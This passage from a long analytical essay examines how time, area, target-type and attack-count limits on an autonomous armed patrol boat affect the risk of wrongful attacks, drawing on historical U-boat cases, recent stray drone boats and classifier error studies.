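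A sister boat's experience makes Klusmeier's claim believable but doesn't prove it. U-2326 had left Stavanger, in Norway, 14 hours before the broadcast and patrolled the same stretch of coast. Its commander, Karl Jobst, reported that it was "almost impossible to receive anything" by radio, either on the surface or with the snorkel aerial. On the morning of 9 May, after the war had ended, he was still stalking a convoy. An escort passed about 200 metres away, and he held his torpedoes only because it was too close. His first complete radio instructions arrived on the night of 11–12 May, a week after the order, according to his account in the U-boat Archive's *Rough Report of U-2326's Operation from 19th/27th April*.

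The commander of U-2511, a larger and more modern submarine, said that he did receive the order, on 4 May, and then made a practice attack on a British cruiser without firing. Another historian has argued that this encounter was impossible, but Hoheisel-Huxmann thinks it very unlikely that the crew made it up. On the other side of the Atlantic, U-853 sank the American coal ship *Black Point* on 5 May, killing 12 people. US forces sank U-881 the next day, and the Naval History and Heritage Command's *H-Gram 047* concludes that U-881 had probably not received the order.

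An autonomous boat could easily fail to receive an order, though it would not disobey one out of ambition, as Klusmeier may have done. Shortly after midnight on 10 May, Jobst heard on Norwegian radio that Germany had surrendered. He didn't know whether to believe it, but when a large convoy passed two hours later, he let it go. The patrol boat would have rejected the broadcast because it accepts only signed messages from its own side. Designers could program it to hold fire after any ceasefire announcement, but then an enemy could stop it from firing by faking one.

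### A ceasefire while the boat is out of contact

Suppose the United States and China announce an immediate ceasefire at hour 30 of the boat's patrol. The boat lost its link at hour nine and has permission to attack until hour 72. For the next 42 hours, it could sink a Chinese warship whose crew believe the fighting is over. Chinese leaders would have no quick way to tell whether the United States had deliberately broken the ceasefire or the boat had not received the order to stop.

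The danger may even rise after the announcement. British seabed detectors picked up U-2336 as it approached its convoy, but according to Scottish Shipwrecks, the operators ignored the signal because peace was only hours away. A warship's crew might likewise switch off defensive systems or sail closer to shore. Merchant ships would return to routes they had avoided, so the boat would meet more civilian traffic than the commander had planned for.

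A firm time limit at least gives negotiators a date. If the US Navy knows that its last isolated weapon loses permission to attack at noon on Thursday, the US and China can start the ceasefire then. They can also start it earlier and warn ships to stay out of particular boxes until Thursday. Starting earlier means telling China where the boats are, and perhaps losing them. The warning also works only if the boats are inside their boxes, which is uncertain after two days without satellite navigation.

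Germany's surrender had a delay of this kind, taking effect almost two days after its representatives signed early on 7 May. The delay was too short for U-2326, whose authorization to attack had no expiry time. For autonomous weapons, the delay has to last until the last authorization still in force expires, so one boat with a month-long authorization could postpone a ceasefire for everyone else or force both sides to accept the risk that it attacks after the ceasefire begins.

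### Shorter periods, listening windows and broadcasts

The simplest remedy is to allow attacks for a shorter time. Cutting the period from seventy-two hours to six would mean the boat could attack for at most six hours after a ceasefire it hadn't heard about, and would raise the share of ships that someone had assessed from 4% to 34%. But the boat then needs a way to get a new authorization. If it has to sail 60 miles at 20 knots to escape the jamming, it spends six hours travelling for every six on patrol, so the navy needs two boats to keep one on patrol. With a 24-hour period, the boat would be on patrol 80% of the time. The map of shipping it collects is also three hours old when it gets back, and by then only 22% of the ships on the map are still in the box.

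A boat can also listen for orders at scheduled times. This suits submarines, which have to come near the surface or raise an aerial to receive most signals and would give themselves away if they did so all day. If the boat listens for ten minutes every six hours and each attempt has an even chance of success, a recall has a 94% chance of getting through within a day. That figure assumes the attempts are independent, but an enemy who jams one is likely to jam the next. An enemy who learned a fixed timetable could block every attempt for three days with only two hours of jamming. The commander and the boat can avoid this by generating irregular times from a shared secret key. A boat that receives nothing should lock its weapons, as it would under lapsing authority, because otherwise scheduled listening gives no protection during heavy jamming.

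One-way broadcasts can reach further. Navies use very-low-frequency radio to send messages across oceans to submarines 10 or 20 metres below the surface. It carries little data, but at 50 bits a second, a short signed cancellation takes only 16 seconds. Because the receiver doesn't reply, the commander can't find out whether the message arrived, and so can't promise the other side that every weapon has stopped. The transmitters are also enormous fixed installations that an enemy could attack early in a war. A broadcast is therefore a useful addition to an expiry time but can't replace it.

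### After permission expires

Once the time limit passes, the boat can return home, sink itself, blow itself up, or make its weapons safe and drift. This has gone wrong several times in Ukraine's war with Russia. The drone boats involved seem to have depended on remote control for their attacks, but an armed boat without a control link is just as dangerous to a passing ship, however it was meant to choose its target.

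A boat that returns home when its time limit expires leaves nothing behind, and its owner keeps an expensive vessel. The limit must expire well before the fuel runs out, and the boat must be able to find its way. If its inertial navigation drifts by a mile an hour from hour nine, by hour 72 the boat could be 63 miles from its estimated position and might head for a neutral coast.

On 7 May 2026, Greek fishermen found a five-metre drone boat in a cave on the island of Lefkada. Its engine was running and it was going in circles, according to The Maritime Executive's *Greek Fisherman Find Ukrainian Drone Boat in the Ionian Sea* (2026). It carried about 100 kilograms of explosives. Investigators first thought it had broken down and might not have come far, Reuters' *Greek probe finds suspected Ukrainian sea drone lost course after malfunction* (2026) reports. According to the Greek news site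 iefimerida, they later concluded from its GPS log that it had come several hundred kilometres, from a point near Sicily, after its satellite control failed.

The boat's control failed before its endurance ran out, and nothing published suggests that a timer had stopped it or made its explosives safe. Greece's defence minister said that it would have sunk a cruise ship if it had hit one (To Vima). Ukraine at first denied that the boat was Ukrainian, but apologized on 6 June (Khomenko, 2026). Greece also wanted Ukraine to withdraw all its remaining combat drones from the Mediterranean, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Greece lodges protest with Ukraine over naval drone found in its waters* (2026). Ukraine can withdraw only the drones it can still contact or find.

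Self-destruction keeps a drone boat's software from the enemy and gets rid of its explosives, but it endangers anyone nearby. On 5 June 2026, a Ukrainian drone boat exploded inside the Romanian port of Constanța, where it had reportedly drifted because of Russian jamming. The explosion damaged the port but hurt nobody. *Ukraine war situation update* (2026), by the conflict monitor ACLED, says that either a deadline or a remote command set off the boat's explosives. Two more drone boats exploded about 90 miles offshore, and a report of another at an unknown position led Romania to alert its whole coast.

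If a deadline set off the explosion at Constanța, the timer may have worked as its makers intended, but the boat was in the wrong place. At two knots, a boat takes 45 hours to drift 90 miles, so a timer much shorter than that would destroy it while it was still well out to sea. A position check could prevent an explosion near land, but a boat that has drifted because of jamming may also be unable to determine its position. The software would then have to either detonate the boat in an unknown place or leave a live weapon adrift.

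Scuttling, which means flooding the hull so that it sinks, is safer for people on the surface. In the Philippine Sea, the wreck would lie several kilometres down, where few could reach it. Much of the Taiwan Strait is less than 100 metres deep, so enemy divers could recover the electronics and trawlers could drag up the explosives. A damaged boat may also fail to sink.

A deactivated boat stays afloat with its fuzes safe. Its hull can still hit a ship at night, and because nobody who finds it can tell that it is safe, disposal teams have to treat every stray drone as live. At the end of September 2025, fishermen towed one into a Turkish harbour near Trabzon, and that December the Romanian navy blew up another 36 nautical miles east of Constanța. In August 2026, anglers near Istanbul found an aerial drone carrying explosives, which naval commandos towed out to sea and destroyed (Xinhua's *Explosive-laden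 UAV found off Istanbul coast, destroyed in controlled blast* (2026)). Within two weeks the Turkish navy had destroyed several more suspected aerial or sea drones, some near an anchorage, according to BlackSeaNews' *Турецькі військові знищили в Чорному морі кілька підозрілих об’єктів*.

The best choice depends on where the boat is when its time runs out, so the commander should set a sequence of actions before launch. The boat might head home if it has fuel and a reliable position, and scuttle itself in deep water if it doesn't. If it can do neither, it could make its fuzes safe, switch on its lights and broadcast a warning to nearby ships. The enemy would also hear the warning and might capture the boat. A navy may therefore prefer explosives and a timer, even though a neutral port may bear the risk.

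## Limiting the type of target

Inside the patrol box and before the deadline, only the limit on target type allows the boat to attack a Chinese destroyer but not a ferry. The boat has to tell them apart using radar, cameras and underwater microphones.

### From "enemy destroyers" to numbers

If the commander permits attacks on enemy destroyers, staff first turn that phrase into a list of ship types. For China, the list might contain the Type 052D and the Type 055, which are about 157 and 180 metres long. Sari describes target selection as people narrowing a pool of candidates in stages, using operational and legal criteria, which means that much of the selection happens before the boat sails.

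Staff then describe those ships by features that sensors can measure, because no sensor can directly measure whether a ship belongs to the enemy. A receiver on the boat can pick up the frequency and pulse pattern of a destroyer's main radar. The boat's own radar gives a rough length, a camera records the outline of the hull and masts, an infrared camera shows hot exhausts, and a hydrophone (an underwater microphone) picks up the rhythm of propellers and engines.

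Each measurement needs an allowance for error. If the boat can misjudge a ship's length by 10%, the permitted range has to run from about 141 to 198 metres to include both types, and a great many ordinary bulk carriers fall within it. A ship's apparent length also depends on the viewing angle. Seen from 30 degrees off the bow, a 157-metre destroyer appears only about 90 metres long, so the software has to work out the ship's heading or wait for a better view.

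Requiring a target to pass both a length test and a radar test excludes most of the bulk carriers that would pass only one. Suppose the two tests' errors are unrelated. If one merchant ship in ten passes the length test and one in a hundred passes the radar test, only one in a thousand passes both. Requiring both tests also misses more destroyers. If each test alone misses 10% of them, the two together miss 19%.

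In *Target profiles* (2020), Richard Moyes of Article 36, a British group that scrutinizes new weapons, distinguishes the target profile (the conditions under which a weapon applies force) from the intended target set (the things its users want to hit). An anti-vehicle mine designed for tanks might go off under any pressure above 150 kilograms, so a tractor could also trigger it. Moyes notes that a narrow profile will miss some intended targets, while a crude one requires tighter controls on where people use the weapon. Commanders therefore need to know everything that fits the profile, including what they do not want to hit.

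The order in which ships arrive also matters when a weapon's target parameters fit ships it is not meant to attack. Article 36's *Autonomous weapons memo for CCW* (2013) explained that a weapon of this kind strikes the first object that fits its parameters. If a bulk carrier that fits them sails past an hour before the intended destroyer, the weapon attacks the bulk carrier.

### Emitters, broad classes and named ships

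The Harpy attacks only radar transmitters, which is one of the narrowest class limits in service. Its manufacturer, Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI), describes it as fully autonomous in the brochure *HARPY* (2025). Users can launch it from canisters on ships and, according to IAI, need no prior intelligence on where the target is. Bode and Watts (2023), in *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability*, could not establish whether any armed force has used the Harpy in its autonomous mode.

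Limiting targets to ships that emit air-defence radar signals protects most civilians well, since fishing boats and tankers do not carry such radars. But the limit does not identify whose radar is transmitting. In April 1972, off North Vietnam, two American Shrike missiles, which home in on radar, hit an American warship, the USS *Worden*, and killed a sailor. An enemy captain can also avoid being targeted by switching off the main radar and navigating with a commercial one, as many warships can. The warship's radar emissions then resemble those of a merchant ship.

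Manufacturers have added cameras so that munitions can find targets that aren't emitting radar signals, but this also widens the range of targets they can attack. IAI's *MINI HARPY* (2025) advertises a smaller munition that combines a radar seeker with visible and infrared cameras and can engage "stationary and moving targets of all types". In a later article, Bode and Watts describe this as a general shift. Newer munitions such as Russia's Lancet-3 can attack many kinds of object, including some that may have been designed for civilian use. Of the 24 loitering munitions they examined, 14 had profiles for attacking people.

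Other weapons target a broad physical class of object. Moyes gives the example of a weapon that targets the heat of any vehicle engine, which would endanger civilian cars wherever they share roads with armoured vehicles. At sea, "submarine", the class CAPTOR targets, is much safer because civilians rarely travel under water. "Large surface ship" is a bad class because it includes merchant ships. In May 1982, during the Falklands War, Argentine aircraft fired two Exocet missiles at a group of British ships. Decoys drew the missiles away from a frigate, and the missiles hit the container ship *Atlantic Conveyor*, killing 12 people. That ship was carrying helicopters for the British forces, but the missiles' radar seekers would have homed in on a neutral container ship in the same way.

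Software can also try to recognize named ship types, such as the Type 052D, from images. Limiting a weapon to such types excludes nearly all merchant ships if the software works. People have made bad mistakes at the same task. In May 1941, British aircrews hunting the German battleship *Bismarck* in poor weather dropped eleven torpedoes at the British cruiser *Sheffield*, which was 70 metres shorter and had two funnels instead of one. The crews had expected no other ship there. The cruiser escaped because of faulty detonators and quick steering.

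| Class limit | What it excludes | What it lets through | How an enemy warship can avoid a match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emitter type | Ships without that radar | Neutral or friendly ships with the same radar, decoy transmitters | Switch the radar off |
| Broad class: large surface ships | Yachts, small fishing boats | Tankers, ferries, hospital ships | Use decoys |
| Broad class: submarines | Ships on the surface | Neutral and friendly submarines | Stay quiet |
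| Named ship type | Most merchant ships, warships of other designs | The same design in another navy, ships that the software mislabels | Change its outline, or sail in fog |

Recognising targets by image also shortens the range at which the boat can attack. Because of the curve of the earth, a camera 4 metres above the water can see the parts of a ship 8 metres above the water only within about 17 kilometres. The boat's missiles can fly 30 kilometres, so a commander who insists on a clear picture of the hull gives up almost half their range, unless the boat can send up a small drone with a camera.

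### How often software gets the type wrong

Most public tests of ship recognition use civilian vessels, since navies keep their recordings of warships secret. Telling a destroyer from a bulk carrier should be easier than telling a tug from a tanker, so the error rates below do not apply directly to the patrol boat. As in those tests, though, the software would probably be less accurate with ships or sensors that were not in its training data.

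*UniqueShip* (Hashemi, Stout and colleagues, 2026) measured how much accuracy falls when software that recognizes ship types by sound is tested on ships it wasn't trained on. Researchers often cut long recordings into short clips and divide the clips at random between training and testing. The same ship then appears in both, so the software can score well by memorizing individual ships instead of learning what a type of ship, such as a tanker, generally sounds like. When Hashemi and colleagues repeated the tests using each ship only for training or only for testing, accuracy on one popular dataset dropped from 89% to 42%.

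In *Cross-Dataset Transfer and Unknown-Class Detection in Imbalanced SAR Ship Classification*, Awais, Reggiannini and colleagues (2026) similarly trained software on radar images of cargo ships, tankers and fishing vessels from one satellite system and tested it on images from another. The table gives the best result in each case. For the radar images, this is the average of the accuracies for the three ship types, so poor accuracy on a rare type lowers the result as much as poor accuracy on a common one.

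| Study | Test data | Familiar ships or sensor | Unfamiliar ships or sensor | Blind guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hashemi and colleagues | VTUAD, sound | 89% | 42% | 20% |
| Hashemi and colleagues | DeepShip, sound | 71% | 59% | 25% |
| Hashemi and colleagues | UniqueShip, sound | 84% | 67% | 20% |
| Awais and colleagues | FUSARShip, radar images | 73% | 33% | 33% |
| Awais and colleagues | OpenSARShip, radar images | 53% | 46% | 33% |

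China has a few dozen destroyers, and the US Navy has presumably recorded many of them, so memorizing individual ships would help the boat recognize its intended targets. But most of the merchant ships it encounters will be new to it, so the lower figures are the better guide to the mistakes that endanger civilians.

Hashemi and colleagues found that doubling the number of ships in the training data raised accuracy by only about 2.5 percentage points. At that rate, going from 67% to 95% would take eleven doublings, which would require far more ships than the world's merchant fleet has. A bigger model may not help. Soti, Sone and colleagues (2026) found in *Towards Deployable Underwater Vessel Classification* that a model small enough for a buoy or glider did slightly better in validation on unfamiliar recordings than one about 70 times its size. Distance also affects performance, which dropped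 severely in *Acoustic Classification of Maritime Vessels using Learnable Filterbanks* (2025) when ships were not at roughly the same distance as in the training recordings.

A model's overall accuracy can look respectable even when the model can't tell types of ship apart. One model that Awais and colleagues tested correctly classified about 64% of the ships in the unfamiliar images, but only because it labelled almost everything a cargo ship and 64% of the ships were cargo ships. It did not recognize a single tanker or fishing vessel. If the software of a weapon limited to destroyers had the same bias toward "destroyer", the weapon would attack nearly every ship it detected.

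The boat will also meet types of ship that were not in its training data, and ordinary classification software has to give every ship one of the labels it was trained on. Ideally, it would report low confidence for unfamiliar types. Awais and colleagues left one type out of the training data and tested whether four measures of uncertainty could detect ships of that type. They scored each measure from 0 to 100, where 50 is no better than chance. When tankers were left out, the best measure scored 88 on one dataset and 58 on the other. A commander could not know in advance which result to expect with an unfamiliar ship in the Philippine Sea.

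Visible-light images of ships from above give better results on common types. The classifier in *AI-Based On-Board Maritime Object Detection for Earth Observation Payload Data Reduction* (2026) gave the wrong type to about 14% of the vessels it found. But four types made up 80% of the vessels. Warships are rare almost everywhere, and the classifier's combined score for finding and labelling ships fell from 69 on the ten most common types to 51 when the test included the rare ones.

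A classifier can also reach high accuracy by relying on a few details. *HullProbe* (2026) trained a classifier to 98.4% accuracy on six ship types, then digitally replaced one part of a ship, such as its hull, with the same part from another. One swap changed the label for about a quarter of the ships. The test covered only 48 ships, and some of the new labels may have been reasonable, since a tanker with a ferry's hull is partly a ferry. Still, a crew could use canvas and scaffolding to attempt the same trick on a real warship, or on a merchant ship that they wanted an autonomous boat to attack.

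Bad weather and darkness make it harder to identify the type of target. *Navigational Safety of Marine Surface Vehicles in Restricted Visibility* (2026) explains that ordinary cameras lose detail in these conditions, while infrared cameras generally have lower resolution and a narrower view. Using both helps, but a boat on a three-day patrol will spend about half its time in the dark, when its ordinary cameras capture less detail.

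### What a ship's type leaves out

Even software that never confused two types would miss facts that determine whether the boat should attack.

A ship's nationality is hard to tell from its design, because several Asian navies operate the same designs. Pakistan has four Tughril-class frigates, which a Shanghai shipyard built as an export version of China's most numerous frigate, the Type 054A. Thailand, a US treaty ally, has had the amphibious ship *Chang* since 2023, and the Chinese navy has eight ships of the same type. China, India and Vietnam all operate Russian-designed Kilo-class submarines. A Chinese weapon would face the same difficulty, since Japan's Kongō-class destroyers closely follow the American Arleigh Burke design, and Taiwan's four largest destroyers once belonged to the US Navy.

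Extra features can separate some of these ships. Pakistan's frigates carry a different main radar from the Chinese ones, which helps tell them apart while the radar is on. At close range, a camera might pick up a hull number or flag. The commander could also leave a shared design out of the target class, but leaving out the Type 054A would exempt about forty Chinese frigates to protect four Pakistani ones that may not be in the area.

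Surrender is harder to detect than a target's type. On 27 August 1941, a British aircraft attacked the German submarine U-570 on the surface south of Iceland. The crew waved a white cloth, and the pilot stopped firing and circled until ships arrived to capture the submarine. Its shape, size and heat had not changed, so software that identified submarines by those features would have attacked again.

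The ICRC warns that there is no single agreed way to surrender. Some states treat a white flag as surrender and others as a request to talk. The ICRC is discussing soldiers, but a ship's surrender is no easier to recognise from 17 kilometres away. The crew might haul down their flag, stop the engines, point the guns away or call on the radio, but a weapon that accepts only signed messages from its own side would not respond to the call. Attacking people who have surrendered is illegal, so an attack may be unlawful even if the weapon identifies the target's class correctly.

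A disabled ship raises a related problem. A destroyer that is burning and cannot move still has a destroyer's outline, and the fire makes it more visible to an infrared camera. The ship may still be able to fight, or its crew may be abandoning it. If the boat is authorized to make two attacks and its first missile caused the damage, the same ship is the most likely target for the second.

The next most likely case is a ship that comes to help. On 22 September 1914, the German submarine U-9 torpedoed the British cruiser *Aboukir* in the North Sea. Two sister ships, *Hogue* and *Cressy*, stopped to pick up survivors, and U-9 sank both. More than 1,400 men died. Rescuing people does not automatically protect an enemy warship from attack, but U-9's captain could see what the ships were doing and chose to attack, whereas the patrol boat would detect only two more ships of the permitted type, both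 stationary.

Designers could add a rule against attacking any ship moving slower than, say, three knots. The rule would spare many ships that had surrendered, broken down or stopped to rescue people, and applying it requires only a measurement of the ship's speed. An enemy captain who learned of the rule could stop whenever a boat came near, but a stationary destroyer is an easy target for other US weapons. The rule would not protect a ship that surrendered while still under way, or one that stopped after the missile was launched.

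Hospital ships must be painted white with large red crosses to show their protected status. China's hospital ship *Peace Ark* is 178 metres long, within two metres of a Type 055 destroyer, so a weapon that identified the destroyer by length alone would also treat the hospital ship as a target. A daylight camera could see the crosses, but an infrared camera at night might not distinguish them from the white paint. States at war must also tell each other the names and dimensions of their hospital ships before using them, so staff can load a list of ships to exclude. That list covers only ships notified before the weapon is launched. If the two governments later agree to let a particular transport carry wounded prisoners home, that ship will not be on the list, and its appearance need not change.

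### Military by nature

The law allows attacks on objects that contribute to military action through their nature, location, purpose or use. A warship qualifies by its nature, whereas a civilian ferry qualifies by its use only while it carries troops. The ICRC argues that autonomous weapons should attack only objects that are military by nature, because the legal status of these objects is unlikely to change between the weapon's activation and its attack. Sensors can also distinguish them more easily from civilian objects. A weapon tuned to the sonar signature, shape and direction of travel of an enemy submarine is unlikely to attack a merchant ship, but one set to attack utility trucks that soldiers have taken over may well hit similar trucks full of fleeing civilians.

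This is roughly the narrowest class a weapon can apply by itself. "Enemy warships whose crews are still fighting" would be narrower and closer to what the law permits, but sensors cannot reliably determine whose ship it is or what its crew intends. So the class still includes the Pakistani frigate and the submarine with the white cloth. The ICRC says only that an object's military nature makes its status less variable, and an attack must still offer a definite military advantage at the time.

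Restricting an autonomous boat to objects that are military by nature would also exclude some lawful targets that many commanders would want to attack. China has rehearsed landings with civilian vehicle ferries, and an invasion of Taiwan would probably depend on them. A ferry carrying tanks is a lawful target, but it has the same hull as one carrying families, so the restricted boat would let it through. That would be a large sacrifice for the defenders, but probably the right one for a weapon that nobody can supervise. Someone with current information about the port where the ferry loaded could still decide to attack it with another weapon.

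States have not agreed to limit autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature". Earlier versions of the text under discussion at the UN talks in Geneva contained this limit, but the July 2026 draft did not. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (August 2026), the ICRC asked states to restore it and said that its removal, together with the lack of a ban on weapons that target people, significantly undermined the text.

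### Open sea and crowded coasts

Limits on the type of target should work better at sea than on land. On land, a tank can hide in a barn and soldiers can use civilian trucks, but only navies operate destroyers. Warships are large, they carry radars and weapons that merchant ships lack, and open water offers little to hide behind. An autonomous boat can also watch a ship for an hour before deciding whether to attack, which few weapons on land can do.

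Near a coast, size is much less useful for telling warships from civilian vessels. China's Type 022 missile boats are about 43 metres long, similar to a large trawler, and an invasion fleet would include even smaller landing craft. A commander who wants to stop them has to extend the target class to sizes at which most vessels are civilian. Radar can also show nearby ships as one. A beam two degrees wide covers about 350 metres at a distance of 10 kilometres, so two trawlers fishing 150 metres apart can look like a single ship as long as a destroyer.

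The share of a weapon's target matches that are wrong depends on the mix of traffic as well as the quality of its software. Suppose the software recognizes 95% of destroyers and mistakes 1% of other vessels for one. In a stretch of open ocean with one destroyer and two merchant ships, about 2% of its matches will be wrong. In a strait with one destroyer, 50 merchant ships and 150 fishing boats, the same software will average two false matches and 0.95 correct ones, so about two-thirds of its matches will be wrong. These figures cover only the ships present at one moment, and each new arrival during a long patrol adds another chance of error.

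Armed uncrewed boats can also pose as other craft. *When appearance and motion disagree* (2026) tests a way to catch them by checking whether a vessel moves as its apparent type should. A vessel that looks like a pleasure boat but approaches a protected ship at more than about 22 knots would raise a flag. The researchers set the limits so that about 5% of innocent encounters would also raise one. That rate is sensible for alerting a guard but too high for firing a missile automatically.

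Even if the boat applies the class test and correctly identifies the destroyer, its missile could hit another ship, because the missile has to find the destroyer again with its own seeker. In the open ocean there may be no other ship within the seeker's range, but in the strait there may be a ferry half a kilometre away. A missile with a cruder test than the boat's could hit the ferry instead, as the Harpoon near Kauai hit the *Jagvivek*. The missile therefore needs a class limit at least as strict as the boat's, though it has a much smaller sensor and only seconds to apply the limit.

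## How the three limits trade against one another

A commander can make up for a small box with a longer patrol, or pair a longer search with software that is stricter about what it accepts as a destroyer. To illustrate with hypothetical figures, suppose the patrol boat has a box 60 nautical miles square, or 3,600 square nautical miles, and permission to attack one Chinese destroyer, once.

### Koopman's search formula

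Search theory began in the US Navy's Anti-Submarine Warfare Operations Research Group during the Second World War, according to *On the True Detection Probability of the Uniformly Optimal Search Plan* (2023). The group needed efficient ways to find enemy submarines, and Bernard Koopman, one of its mathematicians, worked out how the chance of finding something grows with the time spent looking.

If the boat can examine any ship within five miles on either side, its search width *W* is 10 miles. At an average speed *u* of 20 knots relative to other ships, it examines 200 square miles an hour, or one-eighteenth of the box's area *A*. It therefore meets any given ship, in the sense of coming close enough to run the target-class test, at a rate of:

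*k = W × u ÷ A = 10 × 20 ÷ 3,600 = 0.056 per hour*

If the boat and the ships move at random, the boat will often search water it has already searched. Koopman's formula allows for this. The chance of meeting a ship that stays in the box for *t* hours is:

*Chance of meeting = 1 − e^(−kt)*

Here *e* is about 2.718. The boat has a 15% chance of meeting the destroyer in three hours and a 74% chance in 24. An orderly sweep would do better against a ship at anchor, because it would cover the whole box in 18 hours, while a random search would have only a 63% chance of meeting the ship in that time. But a moving ship can enter water the boat has just searched, so the random formula is a reasonable starting point.

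### Ten neutral vessels

Neutral vessels also pass through the box, with about ten there at any time. The software has a 1% chance of mistaking each one it meets for a destroyer. That error rate is much lower than published classifiers achieve on unfamiliar civilian ships, though a destroyer should be easier to tell apart from them. The software recognizes the real destroyer 90% of the time.

| Length of patrol | Destroyer present: boat attacks it | Destroyer present: boat attacks a neutral vessel | Destroyer absent: boat attacks a neutral vessel |
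|---|---|---|---|
| 3 hours | 14% | 1.5% | 1.7% |
| 6 hours | 26% | 2.8% | 3.3% |
| 24 hours | 66% | 7.4% | 12% |
| 72 hours | 88% | 9.8% | 33% |

When the destroyer is there, one attack in ten is wrongful, however long the patrol lasts. A longer patrol makes an attack more likely, but it raises the chances of hitting the destroyer and of hitting a neutral vessel in the same proportion. With *n* neutral vessels, a chance *f* of mistaking each one and a chance *r* of recognizing the destroyer:

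*Wrongful share of attacks = (n × f) ÷ (n × f + r) = 0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.9) = 10%*

The time *t* does not appear in this formula. *Optimal Control of Sensor Threshold for Autonomous Wide Area Search Munitions* (Kish, Jacques and Pachter, 2005), from the US Air Force Institute of Technology, derives the same result for a flying munition that can attack only once and searches among randomly scattered targets and objects that resemble them.

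If the destroyer is absent, every attack is wrongful, so extending the patrol from 24 hours to 72 adds 21 percentage points to the chance of a wrongful attack and has no military benefit. If the destroyer is present, the same extension adds 22 points to the chance of hitting it and only about two to the chance of hitting a neutral vessel. The time limit therefore matters most when the intelligence was wrong, which the commander can't know when signing the authorization.

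### A long search is itself evidence

If a boat searches for a day without attacking anything, that is evidence that the intelligence was wrong. Suppose the commander initially thought there was a 50% chance that the destroyer was in the box. After 24 hours without an attack, that chance falls to 23%, because the boat would probably have found and attacked the destroyer by then if it were there. The chance falls to 8% after 48 hours and 3% after 72 hours.

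The neutral vessels are still there, so the next attack becomes more and more likely to be a mistake. The chance that an attack is wrongful is 18% at the start of the patrol, 32% after 24 hours without an attack, 57% after 48 hours, and 81% after 72 hours. A commander could reasonably end the boat's permission to attack at about 40 hours, when an attack becomes as likely to hit a neutral vessel as the destroyer, or earlier if sinking a neutral vessel would do more harm than sinking the destroyer would do good.

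Kish and colleagues found that if a weapon is designed only to maximize its chance of hitting a target, and nothing penalizes wrongful attacks, the best plan is to loosen the recognition test as the search nears its end, a tactic they call "go for broke". Their model assigns no value to a munition that comes down unused, and it assumes that there are targets to find. In the two scenarios where real and false targets were mixed evenly, varying the test during the flight improved the chance of hitting a target by at most 3.6% compared with a fixed test, so a commander who forbids the software to loosen the test loses very little effectiveness.

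### Changing one limit to pay for another

The table below changes one input at a time and leaves the others as they were.

| Change | Wrongful share of attacks if the destroyer is present | Chance of a wrongful attack in 24 hours if it is absent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 12% |
| Two neutral vessels instead of ten | 2% | 3% |
| Fifty neutral vessels | 36% | 49% |
| 0.1% chance of a mistake instead of 1% | 1% | 1% |
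| 3% chance of a mistake | 25% | 33% |
| Software recognizes the destroyer 50% of the time | 17% | 12% |
| Search width of 20 miles | 10% | 23% |

Doubling the sensor's search width does not improve the wrongful share, because the boat also meets neutral vessels twice as often. If the destroyer is absent, the wider search nearly doubles the risk. A commander who gives the boat a longer-range sensor should therefore consider shortening the patrol.

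Combining a stricter test with a longer time limit can reduce the risk of a wrongful attack without reducing the chance of attacking the real target, even though a stricter test misses more real targets. In the model that Kish and colleagues use, a test strict enough to lower recognition from 90% to 50% also cuts mistakes about eightfold. If the patrol boat's software behaved in the same way, the boat would need about 40 hours instead of 24 to have the same 66% chance of attacking the destroyer. The risk of a wrongful attack would fall from 7.4% to 1.7% with the destroyer present, and from 12% to 2.7% with it absent. However, the destroyer would have to stay in the box for 40 hours, and one crossing at 20 knots would leave in three.

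In one example, Kish and colleagues had a munition look for a single target in an area with an average of 25 objects that could fool it. The setting that hit the target most often did so 54% of the time and hit something else 32% of the time. When they capped wrongful attacks at 20%, the munition still hit the target 48% of the time.

The effect of shrinking the box is harder to judge, because a smaller box is less likely to contain the destroyer. Jacques (2002), in *Modeling Considerations for Wide Area Search Munition Effectiveness Analysis*, accounts for this with a separate factor, the probability that the target is in the search area. Suppose that probability is 90% for the full box and 60% for a box half the size, with the same density of shipping. On a three-hour patrol, the smaller box is slightly better. The boat has a 15% chance of attacking the destroyer in the smaller box and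 a 12% chance in the full box, with a 1.5% chance of a wrongful attack in either. On a 72-hour patrol, the smaller box is worse on both counts. Halving the box lowers the chance of attacking the destroyer from 80% to 57% and raises the chance of a wrongful attack from 12% to 16%.

A small area limit doesn't make up for a long patrol, so it needs a short time limit as well. If the destroyer is somewhere else, a boat confined to a small area for three days keeps examining neutral vessels, and the longer it does so, the more likely its software is to make a mistake.

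Kish and colleagues also considered a target whose position is roughly known, with the munition spiralling outward from the likeliest point. When it had to search a very large circle using the same recognition test throughout, keeping wrongful attacks to 20% cut its chance of hitting the target from 62% to 6%. It did far better when it could stop attacking beyond a certain distance from the starting point. This calculated distance was in effect an area limit, and it shrank as the permitted risk of a wrongful attack fell.

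### The cap on attacks

The example so far allows one attack. If the commander allows two, the boat can try again after a mistake, and its chance of attacking the destroyer in 72 hours rises from 88% to 97%. But the average number of wrongful attacks more than triples, from 0.10 to 0.34 a patrol, because in most patrols the first attack hits the destroyer, and any second attack can then only hit the wreck or a neutral vessel.

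A rule to stop once the destroyer is sunk would not help, because the software classified everything it attacked as a destroyer and can't distinguish a correct attack from a mistaken one. A boat sent after one ship should have a cap of one missile, unless sinking that ship takes several. In that case the commander could allow several missiles in a single attack on that ship alone.

With no destroyer in the box, the cap makes little difference as long as mistakes are rare and unrelated. Over 72 hours, the average number of wrongful attacks is 0.39 with a cap of two and 0.40 with all eight missiles available. The cap mainly protects against software that is worse than its tests suggested. If an undetected fault makes the software mistake 10% of neutral vessels for destroyers instead of 1%, the boat makes about four wrongful attacks with all eight missiles available and 1.9 with a cap of two.

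### Many boats with the same software

A commander might accept the risk that one boat attacks a neutral vessel, but the risk grows with the number of boats. If 20 boats search the box for 24 hours with the destroyer absent, and each can attack once, there is a 93% chance that at least one attacks a neutral vessel, and on average two or three do. A three-hour limit lowers the chance of at least one such attack to 28%.

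This assumes that the boats' mistakes are unrelated, which is unlikely if they run the same software. Jacques calls the assumption "not strictly valid" and gives an example with three kinds of object, which a munition mistakes for a target 5%, 10% and 20% of the time, for an overall average of 10%. If one munition has already mistaken an object for a target, the object probably belongs to one of the more confusing kinds, so the chance that a second munition makes the same mistake rises to 14.5%.

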